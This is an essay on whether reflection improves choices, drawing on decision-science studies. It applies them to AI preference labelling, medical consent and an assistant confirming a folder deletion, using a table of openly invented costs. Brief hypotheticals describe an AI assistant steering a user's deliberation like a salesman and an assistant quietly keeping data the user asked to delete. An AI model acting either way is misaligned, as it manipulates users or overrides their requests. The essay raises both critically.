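In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested whether people choose better after analysing their reasons. In the first experiment, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had.

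In the second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, and that people who rate many features see less difference between the options.

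The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes some weaknesses in the jam result. Most students tasted all the jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed up their memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, though a sample of five is too small to prove much. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just written, in case the researchers were checking for consistency.

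A more basic problem is that people can know what they like and still disagree with experts. A student who enjoys a jam that experts find too sweet hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They let people choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster only has to please the person who looks at it, so the immediate feeling is a good basis for choosing one.

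Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, found across five experiments that deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. Their explanation is that people who deliberate weigh the same information differently on different occasions, especially when it is complex. If so, a considered answer could do worse on the re-asking test than an unconsidered one.

Dijksterhuis also made the bolder claim that distraction can lead to better choices than deliberation, but later studies failed to support it. In one experiment, people read 40 facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time and in random order. Some then solved anagrams before choosing, and 60% of them picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking. But the thinkers had to work from memory, and the experimenters had decided which car was best, in some studies by counting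 cupholders as equal to fuel economy. A later experiment with almost 400 people varied the conditions, and about 60% chose the best option however they had spent the time. *On making the right choice*, which combined a meta-analysis with a large replication, found no reliable evidence that distraction beats deliberation.

These replications make it harder to believe that thinking generally harms decisions, though they don't test the jam or poster results directly. In some follow-up studies, people rated how much each feature mattered to them. Most then chose the option their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered immediately.

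People may also know more about their choices than the jam study suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people who chose between homes or films described their decision process more accurately than observers could. But the observers were also fairly accurate, so some of this accuracy doesn't require looking inward.

The kind of reflection seems to matter more than the amount. Listing reasons for a taste can replace a sound intuition with a poor argument, and annotators who compare the tone of two greetings are in a similar position to the jam tasters. Opening a folder to see what it contains gives a person a new fact, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this makes decisions worse. Checking whether a reply is true is more like opening the folder.

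Designers should also be wary of overvaluing careful thought. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants read about people who reasoned quickly or slowly. They rated the slow reasoners more highly even when both were described as 95% accurate.

### Is there a true preference to find?

Many economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to work out what the person would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this question often has no answer. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They then give him perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control, but leave his feelings as they were.

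The improved Joe knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. He still needs some way to weigh health against enjoyment, and better reasoning doesn't supply one. If he hasn't settled how to weigh them, he can take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of logic. The original Joe therefore needn't have a hidden preference that the layout of the counter distorts.

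Infante and colleagues make the same point about a real case of reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage described a choice between gambles A and B, and another between C and D. The table shows the four gambles as prizes in a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
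| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, and so did Savage at first. But A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. His own theory therefore required him to choose either A and C or B and D. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from D to C, and felt he had corrected an error.

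Savage had to give up one of his choices to be consistent with his theory, but the theory didn't determine which. He decided by consulting his feelings about a third choice, in which he was more confident. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone who trusted their preference for D more could have given up A instead and been just as consistent.

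The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a mistake without imagining a perfectly rational person inside the real one. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each binge right afterwards, it seems safe to say that she would rather not binge. Infante and colleagues answered that even this example relies on a hidden rational agent. That seems too strong, because she actually feels and expresses both her regret and her concern for her health. They also accept in their original paper that a household that picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has probably made a mistake.

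The two sides disagree more about how common such cases are than about the cases themselves. When a person has a clear goal but has missed a fact, reflection can find an existing answer, but in Joe's case it would have to create one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which gives no ranking when choices conflict, describes Joe's case more accurately than a method that always produces an answer.

### Who supplies the arguments?

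Reflection can also produce a defence of whatever answer people believe they gave, as when workers praised chatbot replies they had originally rejected.

Other people can exploit this. *Trust your gut* (2009), a press release about Nordgren and Dijksterhuis's research, describes a car that is safe but expensive, uses a lot of fuel and is hard to handle. A salesman might encourage the buyer to go through the pros and cons carefully while repeatedly mentioning safety. The buyer does deliberate, but the salesman has influenced how much weight each point gets.

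An AI assistant that helps a user think something over can steer the user's answer as a salesman can, and it has more arguments available. One remedy is for the assistant to let the user ask the questions and to supply facts the user can check. Another is to compare what people decide after hearing the arguments in different orders or from opposing sides. If a user's decision depends on who spoke last, it isn't settled, even if the user had extra time to think.

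### A quick no and a quick yes

Whether someone has consented is a separate question from what they prefer. A patient doesn't need a good reason to refuse surgery, because refusing only leaves in place the surgeon's duty not to cut. If she says no within a second but would have agreed after a week's thought, the surgeon still lacks permission, because the patient hasn't given it.

A quick yes needs more scrutiny than a quick no. When the action is irreversible, the person who asked has good reason to make sure that the other understood. Someone who wrongly refuses an operation can usually agree to it later, but someone who wrongly agrees can't undo it. Preference labels don't have this asymmetry, because neither choice protects a boundary, and a quick pick of reply A is the same kind of evidence as a quick pick of reply B.

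The asymmetry depends on what an answer allows, not on whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Suppose an agent is uploading a user's private files to a stranger and asks, "Shall I stop the upload?" A reflexive "no" lets the upload continue, but it shouldn't count as consent to the upload.

Urgent treatment is a harder case, because refusing can be as irreversible as agreeing. A patient with a burst appendix who says no in a panic may die before she has time to reconsider. Doctors then can't justify respecting a quick no on the grounds that she can change her mind later, though they still have the other reason, that it is her body.

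Under English law, this depends on whether the patient was able to decide. In *Re MB* (1997), a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean but refused the anaesthetic because she was terrified of needles. The Court of Appeal held that panic had temporarily taken away her capacity to decide, so doctors could go ahead in her best interests. It also said that a woman who has capacity may refuse for irrational reasons or for none, even if she or the baby might die.

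This seems the right test, although it is hard to apply. The court set her refusal aside because fear had stopped her from weighing one step required for an operation she wanted, not because she had refused quickly or would have regretted it. A Jehovah's Witness who instantly refuses a blood transfusion is different, because she may have made that decision years ago. Before overriding anyone, doctors should explain the danger, ask again and look for a less frightening method. They also have to judge capacity under pressure, and may be tempted to conclude that a patient lacks it whenever she disagrees with them.

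### The costs of insisting on reflection

A developer who spends 30 seconds on each of 100 consent prompts a day loses 50 minutes. Most people have better uses for that time, so it can be reasonable to rely on a habit that reflects an earlier decision, or to let someone else decide. Someone who lets a trusted colleague choose the software has considered whom to trust, which may be the only part of the question they can judge well.

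Letting someone decide which answers are "real" creates a more serious risk, because they can find a reason to doubt any answer they don't like. Suppose 50 of 100 users grant a request and 50 refuse it, and a fifth of each group would change their answer if asked again. A company that asks again only the users who refused ends up with 60 approvals, while asking everyone again would leave it with 50. The company could still truthfully describe each new approval as more considered than the refusal it replaced.

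Doubts about an answer can justify a pause, an explanation or a safer version of the action, but not acting as if the person had given the opposite answer. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices. Joe, for example, may be quite happy to be someone who takes whatever is at the front.

### More than preferences

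In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that satisfying preferences, even considered ones, is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that serving informed preferences solves part of the problem. For example, if someone wants a product only because they are wrong about what it does, the assistant can aim for what they would want if they knew what it does.

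But people's values can change without becoming better informed. Someone may practise an art form to come to love it, or learn to want less because they live under oppression. They would give different considered answers before and after the change, and neither answer is simply a corrected version of the other. An assistant that tries to satisfy whatever the person currently wants may also shape those wants.

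Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role. They suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume a preference in one setting carries over to another. When the person faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It leaves room for the person's values to change without manipulating them, and it considers other people's interests. If a user wants to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to talk them out of it and might refuse to help.

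Annotators who provide preference labels usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, which isn't the same as saying what they would like for themselves. An annotator who enjoys flattery can correctly mark the flattering reply as worse. The goal of such labels is a considered judgment about a standard, and the annotator's own settled tastes may be irrelevant.

This doesn't remove the need to tell considered answers from careless ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should negotiate the standards for good assistance, and they don't give a final list. People can answer questions about those standards as hastily as any others. An assistant with firm ideas about its role could also become paternalistic, although the proposed standards include respect for the user's autonomy. Their approach does explain why a good assistant might check a careless yes even when the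 user would rather not be bothered.

### Two seconds to delete a folder

Suppose an assistant asks to delete a folder and the user says yes after two seconds. The assistant could delete it at once, ask "Are you sure?", show the user what would be lost, or move the folder to a place where the user can restore it for 30 days.

The table compares these options using invented numbers. In this example, 2% of such quick approvals are mistakes. Asking again takes two seconds and catches 10% of them. Showing the consequences takes 15 seconds and catches 60%. With a recoverable deletion, the user notices 90% of mistakes in time and needs a minute to restore the folder. Each figure in the table combines the user's time and the work needed to replace lost files, averaged per request.

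| Response to the quick yes | Only copy of 40 hours' work | Files that take 5 minutes to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 48 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Ask again | 43 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Show the consequences | 19 minutes | 17 seconds |
| Make the deletion recoverable | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Show the consequences and make it recoverable | 2 minutes | 16 seconds |

For the files that are easy to rebuild, showing the consequences causes more trouble than it prevents. For the only copy of someone's work, deleting at once is clearly the worst option, and asking again barely helps. Making the deletion recoverable works well in both cases because the assistant doesn't have to work out whether the user was paying attention, and the user can reflect later, when they miss the folder.

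However, a recoverable deletion isn't always what the user agreed to. Someone who deletes private photographs or a leaked password wants them gone, and an assistant that quietly keeps a copy has ignored the request. The assistant should say that it is keeping a copy and offer to erase it immediately. Because an erased copy can't be restored, it should first show the user exactly what it will erase.

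The two-second response time is also hard to interpret without knowing what came before it. If the user had just spent ten minutes going through the folder and then asked the assistant to delete it, the quick yes only confirms a decision they had already considered. If the assistant proposed the deletion in the middle of another task, the user may not know which folder it means. And if the user says no after two seconds, the assistant should leave the folder alone, since keeping it only uses some disk space and the user can still delete it later.
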